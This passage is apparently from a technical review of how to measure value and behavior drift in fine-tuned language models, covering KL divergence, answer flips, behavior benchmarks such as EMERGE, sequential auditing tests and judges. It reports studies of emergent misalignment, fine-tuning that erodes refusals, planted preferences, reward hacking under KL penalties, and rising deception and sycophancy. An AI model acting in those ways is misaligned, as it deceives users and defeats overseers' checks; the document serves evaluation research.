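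$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}}\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi_{\text{new}}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

A difference of 0.01 nats per token is small. Pinsker's bound implies that the probability of any next-token event has changed by at most about 7 percentage points. Over 500 tokens, however, the difference adds up to 500 × 0.01 = 5 nats. A typical response is then $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable under the fine-tuned model as under the reference model, and Pinsker's bound exceeds 1, so it no longer limits how much a probability can change.

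The sum doesn't show how the 5 nats are distributed across tokens. A model has a KL of 5 nats if its only change is that it now opens every answer with "Certainly", where the reference model did so once in 148 answers. A model that has become slightly more cautious in every word choice can have the same KL. Dividing by 500 tokens gives 0.01 nats per token in both cases.

KL per response also depends on length. If fine-tuning doubles the length of a model's answers and the per-token difference stays the same, KL per response doubles. Dividing by length removes this effect, but then a crucial change in the first sentence counts for less the longer the answer is. A plot of KL by position avoids both problems, and several studies of safety training use one.

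### Reasoning traces

Many current models write out a reasoning trace $z$ before the answer $y$, and the trace is often much longer than the answer. The chain rule splits the KL accordingly:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{trace and answer}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{new}}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x,z)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

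*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* uses this formula to explain why reasoning models drift so far. A 2,000-token trace that differs by 0.02 nats per token contributes 40 nats. A 50-token answer that differs by 0.002 nats per token, conditional on the trace, contributes 0.1 nats. The total of 40.1 nats would suggest a different model, even if users receive the same answers as before.

The second term compares the answers that the two models would give after the same trace, but users get each model's answer after its own trace. If the new traces tend to reach other conclusions, the answers can change a lot while the second term stays near zero, so reporting only that term can hide the change. By the data-processing inequality, the KL between the answers alone is no larger than the total. This KL is hard to compute because the probability of an answer is a sum over every trace that could lead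 to it. In practice, a tester has to sample answers and compare them in another way.

The paper compares the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with three small reasoning models and with its base model. The table gives the reverse KL, in nats, on three of the paper's prompt sets.

| Model and how it was trained | News questions | Ethics questions | Toxicity prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (instruction tuning, measured from base) | 13.4 | 8.6 | 23.4 |
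| DeepScaleR-1.5B (reinforcement learning) | 8.5 | 19.3 | 345.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (imitation of a stronger reasoning model) | 12.3 | 26.6 | 357.4 |
| s1.1-1.5B (SFT on reasoning traces) | 294.3 | 409.6 | 474.2 |

The same model trained with reinforcement learning differs from its starting point by 8.5 nats on one prompt set and 345.7 nats on another, so no single figure describes how much a model has changed.

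The paper finds that the models with the largest KL tend to have deteriorated most, but calls this analysis diagnostic rather than causal. The models trained by SFT fit the pattern, with an average toxicity score of 40.9% when the system prompt forbade toxic language, against 13.5% for the instruction-tuned models. The distilled models don't fit it, because their toxicity was practically unchanged at 13.8% despite a KL of 330 nats on these prompts. The models trained by reinforcement learning had a slightly lower KL, 325 nats, but a higher toxicity, 20.9%. The comparison is rough because each toxicity score averages several models trained by the same method, while each KL comes from one model. The toxicity scores also cover only the final answer, so a long trace may well account for much of the distilled model's KL.

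### How large a typical change is

Whether 5 nats or 300 is a lot depends on how much models differ for other reasons. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compares public models on 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text, and reports the results in bits per byte. A bit is 0.69 nats. A byte is roughly one English letter, so the unit doesn't depend on how a model divides text into tokens.

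Across 66 pairs of a fine-tuned model and its base, the median KL was 0.40 bits per byte. The median was 0.95 for randomly chosen pairs of models of the same type, such as two Llama 3 derivatives, and 2.2 for pairs of any type. Retraining the same small model from a different random starting point gave 0.12. A typical fine-tune changes a model noticeably but leaves it closer to its base than to most models of the same type. Some fine-tunes change the model much more, which raises the mean to 1.5 bits per byte, almost four times the median.

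Storing a model's weights as 8-bit numbers produced a median change of 0.44 bits per byte, slightly more than the typical fine-tune. Developers use this kind of rounding to save memory, not to retrain a model's values.

The method explains part of this. For each passage, Kishino and colleagues subtract one model's log-likelihood from the other's, then estimate KL as half the variance of these differences across passages. This is a good approximation when two models are very close. But 0.40 bits per byte is about 270 nats for an average-length passage, which isn't close, so the scale is better for comparing kinds of change than for measuring exact values. The passages are also existing texts rather than replies to users, so a model could stop refusing harmful requests and still assign nearly the same probabilities to encyclopedia articles and computer code. Kishino and colleagues found consistent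 results with other random passages from the Pile, but they didn't examine texts from other domains.

### From divergence to changed choices

A tester may care less about nats than about how often the two versions would choose different tokens. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, made 802 copies of 19 open models, compressed or otherwise perturbed by methods such as rounding the weights, deleting some of them, removing whole layers and adding random noise. Felicio then ran each copy and its original on the same text. At every position, Felicio computed the KL and the total variation between their next-token distributions and checked for a flip, meaning that their most likely tokens differed.

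The rate of flips was close to the average total variation. The ratio between them had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. If the average total variation is 0.04, the most likely token has changed at about 4% of positions.

No single factor converts KL divergence into flips, which are changes in the most likely token. A small disturbance of size $\epsilon$ shifts the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to $\epsilon$, while KL grows with $\epsilon^2$. Flips therefore grow roughly with the square root of KL, but the factor relating them varied more than fourfold, from 0.13 to 0.565, depending on the model and the text.

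Most of this variation arises because reports average KL over tokens before anyone takes the square root. Suppose one copy has a KL of 0.01 nats at every token, and another has 1 nat at one token in a hundred and zero elsewhere. Both average 0.01, and the square root of that average is 0.1. If we take the square root at each token first and then average, we get 0.1 for the first copy and 0.01 for the second, where only one token in a hundred could have flipped. School math problems resemble the second copy, because most tokens in a worked solution are nearly certain and the divergence is concentrated in a few. In ordinary prose the divergence is spread more evenly.

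Within one model and one text collection, KL ranked the copies almost perfectly by number of flips. When Felicio compared copies across models and texts, the copy with more flips had the lower KL from its original in 10.8% of pairs and the lower total variation in 1.3%.

This study examined compression, not fine-tuning, and Felicio writes that fine-tuning "must be checked, not assumed". The explanation for the ratio near 1 depends on the disturbances acting like random noise on the model's token scores. Fine-tuning pushes these scores in particular directions, so a model trained to refuse might have far more or far fewer flips than its total variation suggests.

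Counting flips also misses changes that matter. If the probability of the token that begins a refusal falls from 99% to 60%, it is still the most likely token, so this isn't a flip, but up to 40% of users may now get an answer. Similar flip rates can also accompany very different changes in accuracy. Felicio compared two ways of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B. Both produced a KL of 0.10 nats and nearly the same flip rate, but one lowered accuracy on math problems by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

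Fine-tuned models with similar KL can also differ in performance. Yuan, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on translations and varied which parts of the network could change. Three of the resulting models had a forward KL between 0.10 and 0.12. Translation scores fell by 9 to 10 points when training updated only the bottom 16 layers, and by 5 to 6 points when it used small added matrices (a method known as LoRA). They rose by 2 to 3 points in the third model, which updated four layers at the bottom and eight at the top, and its average on general tests of reasoning and coding didn't fall. These are changes of skill, but the formula for KL treats changes of values the same way.

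### Value changes that token probabilities reveal

KL is much more informative on prompts that allow few irrelevant differences between responses. A safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests, so a large KL on such requests probably reflects a change in the refusals.

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how fine-tuning on harmless instructions can weaken a model's refusals. They scored every example in two ordinary datasets by how strongly it would push the model's activations toward compliance. They then trained separate models on the 1,000 highest-scoring and the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples. The original Llama 3 8B gave harmful responses to 5.9% of the requests in one benchmark. The rate was 91% after training on the high-scoring examples from the Dolly dataset and 1.4% after training on the low-scoring ones.

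They then measured KL from the original model, token by token, on the harmful requests of the same benchmark. It was minimal for models trained on low-risk data and large for those trained on high-risk data, especially in the first few tokens, which usually determine whether the reply is a refusal or an answer. Here KL separates the two kinds of training data even though both look harmless to a reader.

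However, KL doesn't show the direction of a change. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trained reasoning models to be safer, and reports high KL from the base model on safety prompts and very low KL on general ones. A tester who saw only the high KL on harmful requests couldn't tell whether the model had become more or less dangerous.

Adding a second reference model can show the direction of the change. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) measures the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the safe original, then subtracts the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and a version with degraded safety. The difference rises as the model moves away from the safe version and toward the unsafe one. This method requires an unsafe model to be produced first, and the result depends on which one is used.

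Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, used the base model as a reference point. Earlier research had produced emergent misalignment by training an assistant to write insecure code. Giordani took a harmful answer from that research, in which the model wishes it could kill humans who are dangerous to it, and computed its log probability under three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Instruction tuning made the answer much less probable than it was under the base model, and further training on insecure code raised its probability back to about the base model's level.

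The probabilities for the next word after "I wish I could" showed the same pattern. The instruction-tuned version favored words like "help" and "provide", while the other two spread probability over more words, including "erase" and "control". Giordani concludes that the insecure code wore away the earlier safety training rather than teaching the model something new.

Token probabilities work best in cases like this one, where the harmful answer is fixed. Differences in style elsewhere don't interfere, and the answer's probability can be measured even if the model never produces it. Giordani shows the result in detail for one answer and reports that it holds across datasets. An alternative explanation is that the fine-tuned model simply became less certain, which would raise the probability of every unlikely answer, including odd but harmless ones. Scoring some harmless answers as well would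 help to distinguish the two explanations. The measurement also covers only one wording of a wish that could be expressed in many ways.

### Where KL goes wrong

Without a fixed answer or a carefully chosen prompt set, KL counts every difference in proportion to its log-ratio, regardless of what the difference means. *EOPSA* (2026) classified the tokens on which a model in safety training differed most from its teacher. Words that expressed a risk, an intention or a turn toward refusal made up 29.0% of these tokens and 48.3% of the KL. The rest of the KL, more than half, came from function words and other tokens that the paper classes as stylistic noise.

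A word may also seem important only because it tends to occur at positions where KL is high regardless of the word. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* therefore subtracts the average KL at the positions where a word appears and attributes the rest to the word.

One remedy is to count only the tokens that matter. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) finds them by comparing an aligned model with its base on harmful questions and picking the tokens whose probabilities differ most. *SafeSteer* restricts its KL to a set of safety tokens during training. Measuring drift this way requires choosing which behavior to look for, a choice that KL seemed to make unnecessary. For example, a list of tokens drawn from refusals to harmful questions will not detect that a model has started to flatter people.

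Averaging over prompts also hides large changes on individual prompts. Suppose a model used to refuse one request 99% of the time and now complies 99% of the time. The KL for that prompt is 4.5 nats, but the average over 1,000 prompts is 0.0045 nats if nothing else has changed. If fine-tuning also adds 0.05 nats of harmless rewording to every prompt, the reversal makes up less than a tenth of the total. Reporting the highest per-prompt values, along with averages for separate groups of prompts, makes such changes easier to detect.

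### Small KL and extreme reward

The most fundamental objection is the heavy-tail result of Kwa and colleagues, which applies even when a tester knows the KL exactly. They developed it for RLHF, where developers reward a model for high scores and penalize its KL from the reference model, hoping that a model that stays close can't exploit mistakes in the scoring. They write the reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the response's true quality and $X$ is the reward model's error.

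In this construction, the reference model produces a response with reward above some very high threshold $t$ with a tiny probability $q$. The new model does so with probability $p=c/t$, which raises the average reward by about $c$ or more. It multiplies the probabilities of all responses above $t$ by the same factor and scales down all the others slightly so that the probabilities still sum to 1.

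Since the new model keeps the relative probabilities within each group, its KL depends only on the two rates:

$$\mathrm{KL}=p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The second term vanishes as $t$ grows, so the first, which is roughly $(c/t)\ln(1/q)$, determines the limit. This product shrinks to zero with a heavy tail, because $\ln(1/q)$ grows more slowly than $t$, but not with an exponential tail, where $\ln(1/q)$ grows as fast as $t$. The table shows this for $c=1$, with $q=t^{-3}$ as the heavy tail and $q=e^{-t}$ as the exponential one. The average reward rises by about 1.5 in the heavy-tailed case and by 1 in the exponential case.

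| Threshold $t$ | KL with a heavy tail (nats) | KL with an exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.0017 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000027 | 1.00 |

A larger $c$ gives a larger gain, and a high enough $t$ again makes the KL arbitrarily small. Kwa and colleagues prove that a language model can produce such a distribution, because the reward depends only on the finished text and a model can assign any probabilities to finished texts.

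If the true quality of responses is light-tailed, its average can't rise as KL goes to zero. The model behaves like the reference model almost all the time, but very rarely writes something that the reward model greatly overrates. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A drift report based on KL would show practically no change.

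Two reward models gave scores that looked mostly light-tailed, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Kwa and colleagues used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Only Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

They also searched for texts that Starling overrates. A model that produced the best one in 1% of its responses would gain only about 0.026 in average reward. Its KL would be 13.35 nats, which is high because Llama was so unlikely to write that text. The known ways of exploiting these reward models therefore require a large KL and add very little reward.

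The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can lead to good outcomes when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. They doubt that the errors are independent in practice, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

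## Change measured by task results and scored behaviors

A tester who doubts that KL reflects a model's behavior can choose a result that matters and count how often it occurs. The tester records each response as a pass or a fail, one option from a list, the name of a tool the model called, or a score for a behavior such as toxicity. Drift is the difference between the rates or score distributions before and after fine-tuning. If an assistant mentioned a risk in 80 of 100 answers before fine-tuning and in 60 afterwards, it has drifted by 20 percentage points, regardless of how much its wording changed.

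### Equal accuracy, different answers

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right both before and after fine-tuning. Ten answers that used to be right are now wrong, and ten that used to be wrong are now right. Accuracy has moved by 0 points, but 20% of the answers have flipped. Opposite changes cancel in an average, whereas a flip count compares the two versions question by question. (Felicio's flips were changes in the most likely token. These are changes in whole answers.)

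In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compressed Llama 2 and Yi chat models by storing their weights at lower precision, using six schemes, and ran seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On multiple-choice tests, also counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the number of changed answers by a further 20–40%.

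Rounding errors correct about as many answers as they spoil, even though, with four options, a right answer can go wrong in three ways and a wrong one can become right in only one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's two most likely options. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the average gap for Llama 2 70B was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

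The rank correlation between flips and KL on MMLU was 0.981. Models with many flips also did markedly worse in an open-ended conversation test, even though their accuracy had barely changed.

These models are old now, and compression, unlike fine-tuning, is supposed to leave behavior unchanged. A flip after fine-tuning may be what the developer wanted, so it makes sense to count the two directions separately. Changes in refusals can also cancel out. A model that starts refusing ten harmless medical questions and answering ten requests for malware has the same refusal rate as before.

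Flip counts also need a noise floor. If a model samples its answers and gets a question right 70% of the time, two runs of the same model disagree on it 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. Testers can avoid this by comparing each version's most likely answer, or by sampling every question many times and comparing success rates.

### What a math score reveals about a preference

Even a flip count covers only the task it was computed on. Subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated training data, is a good test of how much a task can miss.

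Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it solve school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. They threw out solutions that mentioned the animal or got the answer wrong, and trained a student on the rest, starting from the same model as the teacher. To measure the preference, they asked 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and computed the probability that the reply would begin with the animal's name. They also tested, as a remedy, a penalty on KL divergence from the original model that is strongest early in training.

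| Training data | GSM8K gain, five models (points) | Rise in animal's probability, five models (points) | GSM8K gain, Gemma-3-4B | Rise in animal's probability, Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a neutral teacher | 25.2 | −0.17 | 29.3 | −0.04 |
| From an animal-loving teacher | 23.0 | 3.32 | 23.9 | 13.32 |
| Same, with the KL penalty | 22.2 | 0.85 | 25.4 | 4.14 |

Accuracy does not distinguish students with a planted preference from those trained on neutral data. The two groups differ by 2.2 points on average, which is less than the uncertainty in either figure. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rose from 30.0% to 61.2% after training on neutral data, and to between 56.1% and 63.7% after training on data from teachers that each favored one of six animals. Gemma scored about 5 points lower than it did with neutral training, but a drop like that has many possible causes and doesn't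 show which animal the teacher favored.

The paper also reports a more obvious change in students trained on French solutions. Their accuracy rose from 29.3% to 59.1%, but they also answered English questions in French 74.6% of the time, averaged over the training run, up from 5.5%. Accuracy depends only on the final number, so it captured the improvement but not the switch to French. Switching languages is a change of form, and a fondness for otters is a trivial preference. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to transmit misalignment this way but could not do so reliably. Their results show that a math score reveals little about other changes in behavior, but they don't show that dangerous values spread easily through math problems.

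Measuring the preference directly can also mislead, because the animals' probabilities changed even during training on neutral data. They changed most for animals the model had often named from the start (a correlation of 0.83). During training on biased data, some probabilities rose sharply and then fell back. A researcher who measures only at the end can miss such a change or mistake an incidental shift for an effect of the biased data, so the fair comparison is with a neutral training run at the same stage.

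### Eight behaviors scored against the starting model

Testers who care about values therefore have to score them directly. EMERGE, the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, scores eight behaviors: abusive language, hostility to humanity, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination (stating invented facts) and sycophancy. It has 3,202 test items, roughly 400 per behavior.

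EMERGE first removes items from the same field as the training data, so a model trained on insecure code doesn't face requests for malware. Both versions of the model then respond to the remaining items, answering each open-ended question ten times. Two model judges score every response from 0 to 100 on the behavior being tested, and a coherent response that scores below 30 counts as misaligned. A refusal is a good outcome when the request is dangerous, but EMERGE excludes refusals when the behavior is hallucination or deception, because they contain no claim to check.

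If $r_{\text{ref}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ are the rates of misaligned responses before and after fine-tuning, the reported shift is

$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{ref}}}{1-r_{\text{ref}}}$$

This shift is the share of the remaining room for deterioration that fine-tuning used up, so it depends heavily on the starting rate. Deception rates were already 0.46 to 0.70 before any fine-tuning. A rise from 0.60 to 0.77 gives a shift of 0.17/0.40 = 0.43, whereas the same 17-point rise from 0.02 gives only 0.17. The scale is also asymmetric: from 0.60, the worst possible shift is +1 and the best is −1.5, so a fall to 0 can outweigh a rise to 1 when shifts are averaged.

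Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. The table gives average shifts for five of the models.

| Model | All eight behaviors | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content | Change in capability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.643 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.275 | −1.7 |
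| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.105 | −5.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.032 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

Gemma-4-31B's average score hardly changed, but the model became much more deceptive. Qwen3.8-27B didn't change at all, perhaps because its unusual architecture meant that the training method adjusted attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. Ministral's result is hard to interpret because the model lost more than 5 points of capability, the level at which EMERGE flags a result as possibly confounded. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed shifts near zero, which is decent evidence that the content of the harmful answers caused most of the change.

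Most earlier studies of emergent misalignment used a single rate, often the share of misaligned answers to eight questions. Across the 104 fine-tuned models, this rate was a good guide to the average shift (rank correlation 0.84) but a poor guide to which behaviors had changed. Among the 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates, the largest difference on any one behavior was typically 0.28, compared with a floor of 0.07 from resampling the items for one model. Models trained on insecure code had an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, although their discrimination score had risen by 0.18.

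### Shifts by category

EMERGE covers fine-tunes chosen because they cause harm. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, instead studied fine-tunes that people had published. They downloaded 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B and gave each one 1,523 prompts from safety benchmarks, sorted into 13 categories. A model judge scored the responses from 1 (complete refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers measured drift in each category as the change in its average score.

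The fine-tuned models were riskier on average in many categories. Qwen models showed relatively large increases in risk for disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. Both families became safer on copyright. In many categories the standard deviation across models was larger than the average shift, so the average is a poor guide to how a newly trained model will have changed. The averages also depend on which models people upload. The collection includes many checkpoints from the same training runs and several models that appear to have had extra safety training.

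The categories differ greatly in size, and labels change more easily in the smaller ones. Yoshida and colleagues label any shift smaller than 0.08 "largely unchanged". Political persuasion has 20 prompts, so a single response that moves from 1 to 3 raises its average by 0.10, enough for "slightly riskier". Violence has 327 prompts, so reaching the same label takes 14 such responses.

### When a loss of skill looks like a loss of safety

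A safety score can also rise or fall because the model no longer writes proper answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on harmless data. One dataset, ARC, consists of science questions with single-letter answers, and some models trained on it also answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe, classified many of these replies as unsafe, even though a single letter gives no help with a harmful request.

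The results for Qwen3-4B use the version with the best task accuracy in each case. Before fine-tuning, 27.0% of the model's responses counted as harmful.

| Fine-tuned on | Task accuracy before | Task accuracy after | Responses judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (one-letter science answers) | 78.2% | 86.9% | 48.7% |
| Science10k (science answers with reasoning) | 29.5% | 75.3% | 14.2% |
| GSM8K (math with worked solutions) | 57.7% | 72.8% | 8.5% |
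| BoolQ (yes/no reading questions) | 87.2% | 90.1% | 5.2% |

A reader of only the last column might conclude that training on multiple-choice science makes a model dangerous and that training on written-out science makes it safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another model, next to the safety score. They also suggest putting the harmful requests into the format the model was trained on.

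EMERGE drops incoherent responses instead. The share of coherent responses from Qwen3-8B fell by 26.5 points on average, so its later rates are based on a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set of responses.

Safety results can also conflict when models are coherent. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was much less harmful than the original model on one set of requests, SORRY-Bench, but more harmful on another, BeaverTails-Intent. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on general instructions, its rate of harmful responses fell over five passes through the data, while its rate of compliance rose overall. A model can comply with a bad request without saying anything harmful, so a conclusion about "safety" would depend on which rate the tester chose.

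The fine-tuning itself adds noise. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports surprising variation in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the training setup. EMERGE has only one training run for each combination of model and dataset, so each result reflects that run more than the dataset.

### A bet against "no change"

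When a developer monitors a model over months and tests it again after every batch of prompts, the probability of a false alarm grows with each test. The auditing test of Richter and colleagues avoids this by treating evidence as winnings in a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with wealth $W_0=1$, and each round goes as follows.

1. Both versions respond to the same prompt, and a scoring program rates the behavior from 0 to 1. Call the scores $b$ for the reference model and $b'$ for the new one.
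2. A small neural network $g$, trained only on earlier rounds, turns each score into a number between −½ and ½. The wealth then changes to

$$W_t=W_{t-1}\times\frac{1+g(b)-g(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

3. If the wealth has reached $1/\alpha$, the test stops and reports a change. With a permitted false alarm rate of $\alpha=0.05$, that means a wealth of 20.
4. Otherwise $g$ trains on all the scores so far, looking for a rule that would have made the wealth grow fastest, and the next round begins.

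The simplest case, with the tolerance $\epsilon$ set to zero, shows why this controls errors. If nothing has changed, $g(b)$ and $g(b')$ have the same average, so the expected wealth stays constant under any rule. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the test runs. If the behavior has changed, $g$ can learn which scores are more typical of the reference model, so the wealth can grow. Wealth that grows by 10% per prompt reaches 20 after 32 prompts, and at 1% it takes 302.

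For a tolerance $\epsilon$ above zero, Richter and colleagues define the distance between two score distributions as the largest average of $g(b)-g(b')$ that any permitted network can achieve. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, the average multiplier is at most $(1+\epsilon)/e^{\epsilon}$, which never exceeds 1, so the 5% guarantee still holds.

The toxicity experiments used three models whose safety training had been weakened by fine-tuning, with ten checkpoints saved from each. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 samples, the test detected a change in even the Llama 3 8B checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time. False alarms stayed below 5% when both sets of responses came from the same model.

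In the translation experiment, they set the tolerance at the change produced by adding worked examples to the prompt, which had raised Llama 3's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 0.168 to 0.177. They then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a separate multilingual model that scored 0.297, and the test detected a change in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples. This change was an improvement, but the test doesn't distinguish improvements from declines, so someone still has to look at the scores.

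### Comparing tool choices

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example to send emails or edit a calendar. Its actions may matter more than its text, and some services return only the tool call. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares models by their tool calls to check whether a provider serves the model it advertises.

The experiment used 20 situations, each with a neutral request and several tools that could all do the job, such as three calendar tools with different names. It ran each model 50 times on every situation, with the tools in random order. The distance between two models is the sum of the squared differences in how often they chose each tool. If one model chooses three tools 60%, 30% and 10% of the time and another chooses them 20%, 70% and 10% of the time, that situation contributes 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, before a constant scaling. This distance is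 the squared MMD with an exact-match kernel. Exact matching works well with half a dozen options, though it fails for long texts.

To estimate the noise floor, Wang and colleagues pool the two models' choices in each situation, randomly reassign them to the two models and recompute the distance. They repeat this 1,000 times and report a difference if the real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 different models and never reported a difference between a model and itself. Adding a system prompt to an unchanged model caused a false alarm in 1 of 15 trials, compared with 10 of 15 for Model Equality Testing, which compares wording.

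Training changed which tools the models chose. A version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason was about 14 times as far from the other four Qwen3 models as they were from each other. But this is little evidence of a change in values, because all the tools on offer were equally acceptable. If one tool deleted a customer's files and another asked for permission first, the same calculation would work, and a difference in how often the models chose each tool would be a value-relevant change. Someone would have to think of that situation in order to test it.

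### Behaviors nobody thought to test

The main objection to this approach is that it finds only the behaviors on the list. EMERGE would not detect that a model had begun to steer users toward one company's products, just as OpenAI's evaluations failed to detect GPT-4o's flattery. Richter and colleagues note that nobody has a dependable scoring function for some important behaviors, such as deception or deliberately underperforming on tests.

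Yoshida and colleagues try to avoid relying on the list by training an added module that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its safety has changed. For Qwen models and categories that the module had not seen in training, the descriptions gave the correct direction of change 56% of the time, a modest gain over the 48% from always giving the most common answer. The person asking the model still has to name a category.

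Being on the list isn't enough if the behavior is rare. If it occurs with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ trials is $1-(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 95% gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

A tester needs about 300 trials to be very likely to see a behavior at least once if its rate is 1%, and about 30,000 if its rate is 1 in 10,000. The rarer behavior would still occur about 100 times a day in a model that has a million conversations daily. Seeing a behavior once doesn't establish that fine-tuning caused it. To detect a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% four times in five, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly 23,500 responses from each version of the model.

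By the same formula, if a behavior never appears in $n$ trials, the tester can be 95% confident that its rate is below about $3/n$. Ten responses to each of 400 questions give 4,000 trials and a limit of 0.075%, but only if the responses are independent. If the behavior depends entirely on the question, there are effectively 400 trials and the limit is 0.75%. Carefully chosen prompts can make the behavior more common and so easier to detect, but the measured rate then applies to those prompts and not to ordinary use.

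### What a percentage point means

Despite this objection, named outcomes are measured in units that people can interpret directly. If compliance with requests for phishing emails rises from 2% to 12%, ten more requests in every hundred succeed, and a bank or a regulator can judge whether that is acceptable without knowing how language models work. To judge whether a change of 0.4 nats is acceptable, anyone would first have to find out which outcomes changed.

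I think most of this reply is right for raw rates, but processing weakens it quickly.

EMERGE's 0.43 is not the rate of any behavior a user would see. A rise of 0.6 on Yoshida and colleagues' five-point scale could mean that 60% of responses became one step worse, or that 15% went from complete refusal to full compliance, which is far more alarming. Publishing the raw rates before and after fine-tuning, with the prompts, lets readers see what changed and how often.

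## Change judged by people and by model judges

Measuring how often a model shows a behavior requires deciding whether each response counts. A program can check a sum or a tool call, but there is no dependable automatic test for flattery or bad advice, so testers ask people or another language model to read the responses. Their judgments depend on the question they are asked.

### Three questions about two answers

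A tester can show a judge one answer from each version of a model and ask how similar they are, which is better, or whether either shows a particular trait, such as flattery. Suppose a user asks whether to vote for a ban on cars in the city center. The reference model argues for the ban, and the fine-tuned model argues against it just as clearly and at the same length. If raters disagree about the ban, each answer may win half the comparisons, which is the same result a tester would get by comparing the reference model with itself. A judge asked which side each answer takes would report a complete reversal. A judge asked about similarity would report some difference, but might give the same score to two answers that support the ban for different reasons.

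If the fine-tuned model still argues for the ban but first praises the user's intelligence, the similarity score stays high and the win rate may rise. Judges would identify the change only if they were asked about flattery.

Ratings that answer the first two questions can fail to show that an answer is wrong. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people how similar various chatbot answers were. In one pair, both answers explain what a linear graph is (a row of points, each joined to the next). The longer answer defines it correctly, but the shorter one says that every point connects to exactly two others, which describes a ring and contradicts its own example. Annotators gave the pair 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning and 1 for similarity of form. In an earlier study, 25 people had given the shorter, incorrect answer the higher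 average score for quality, 3.92 out of 5 against 3.20.

### What makes two answers seem similar

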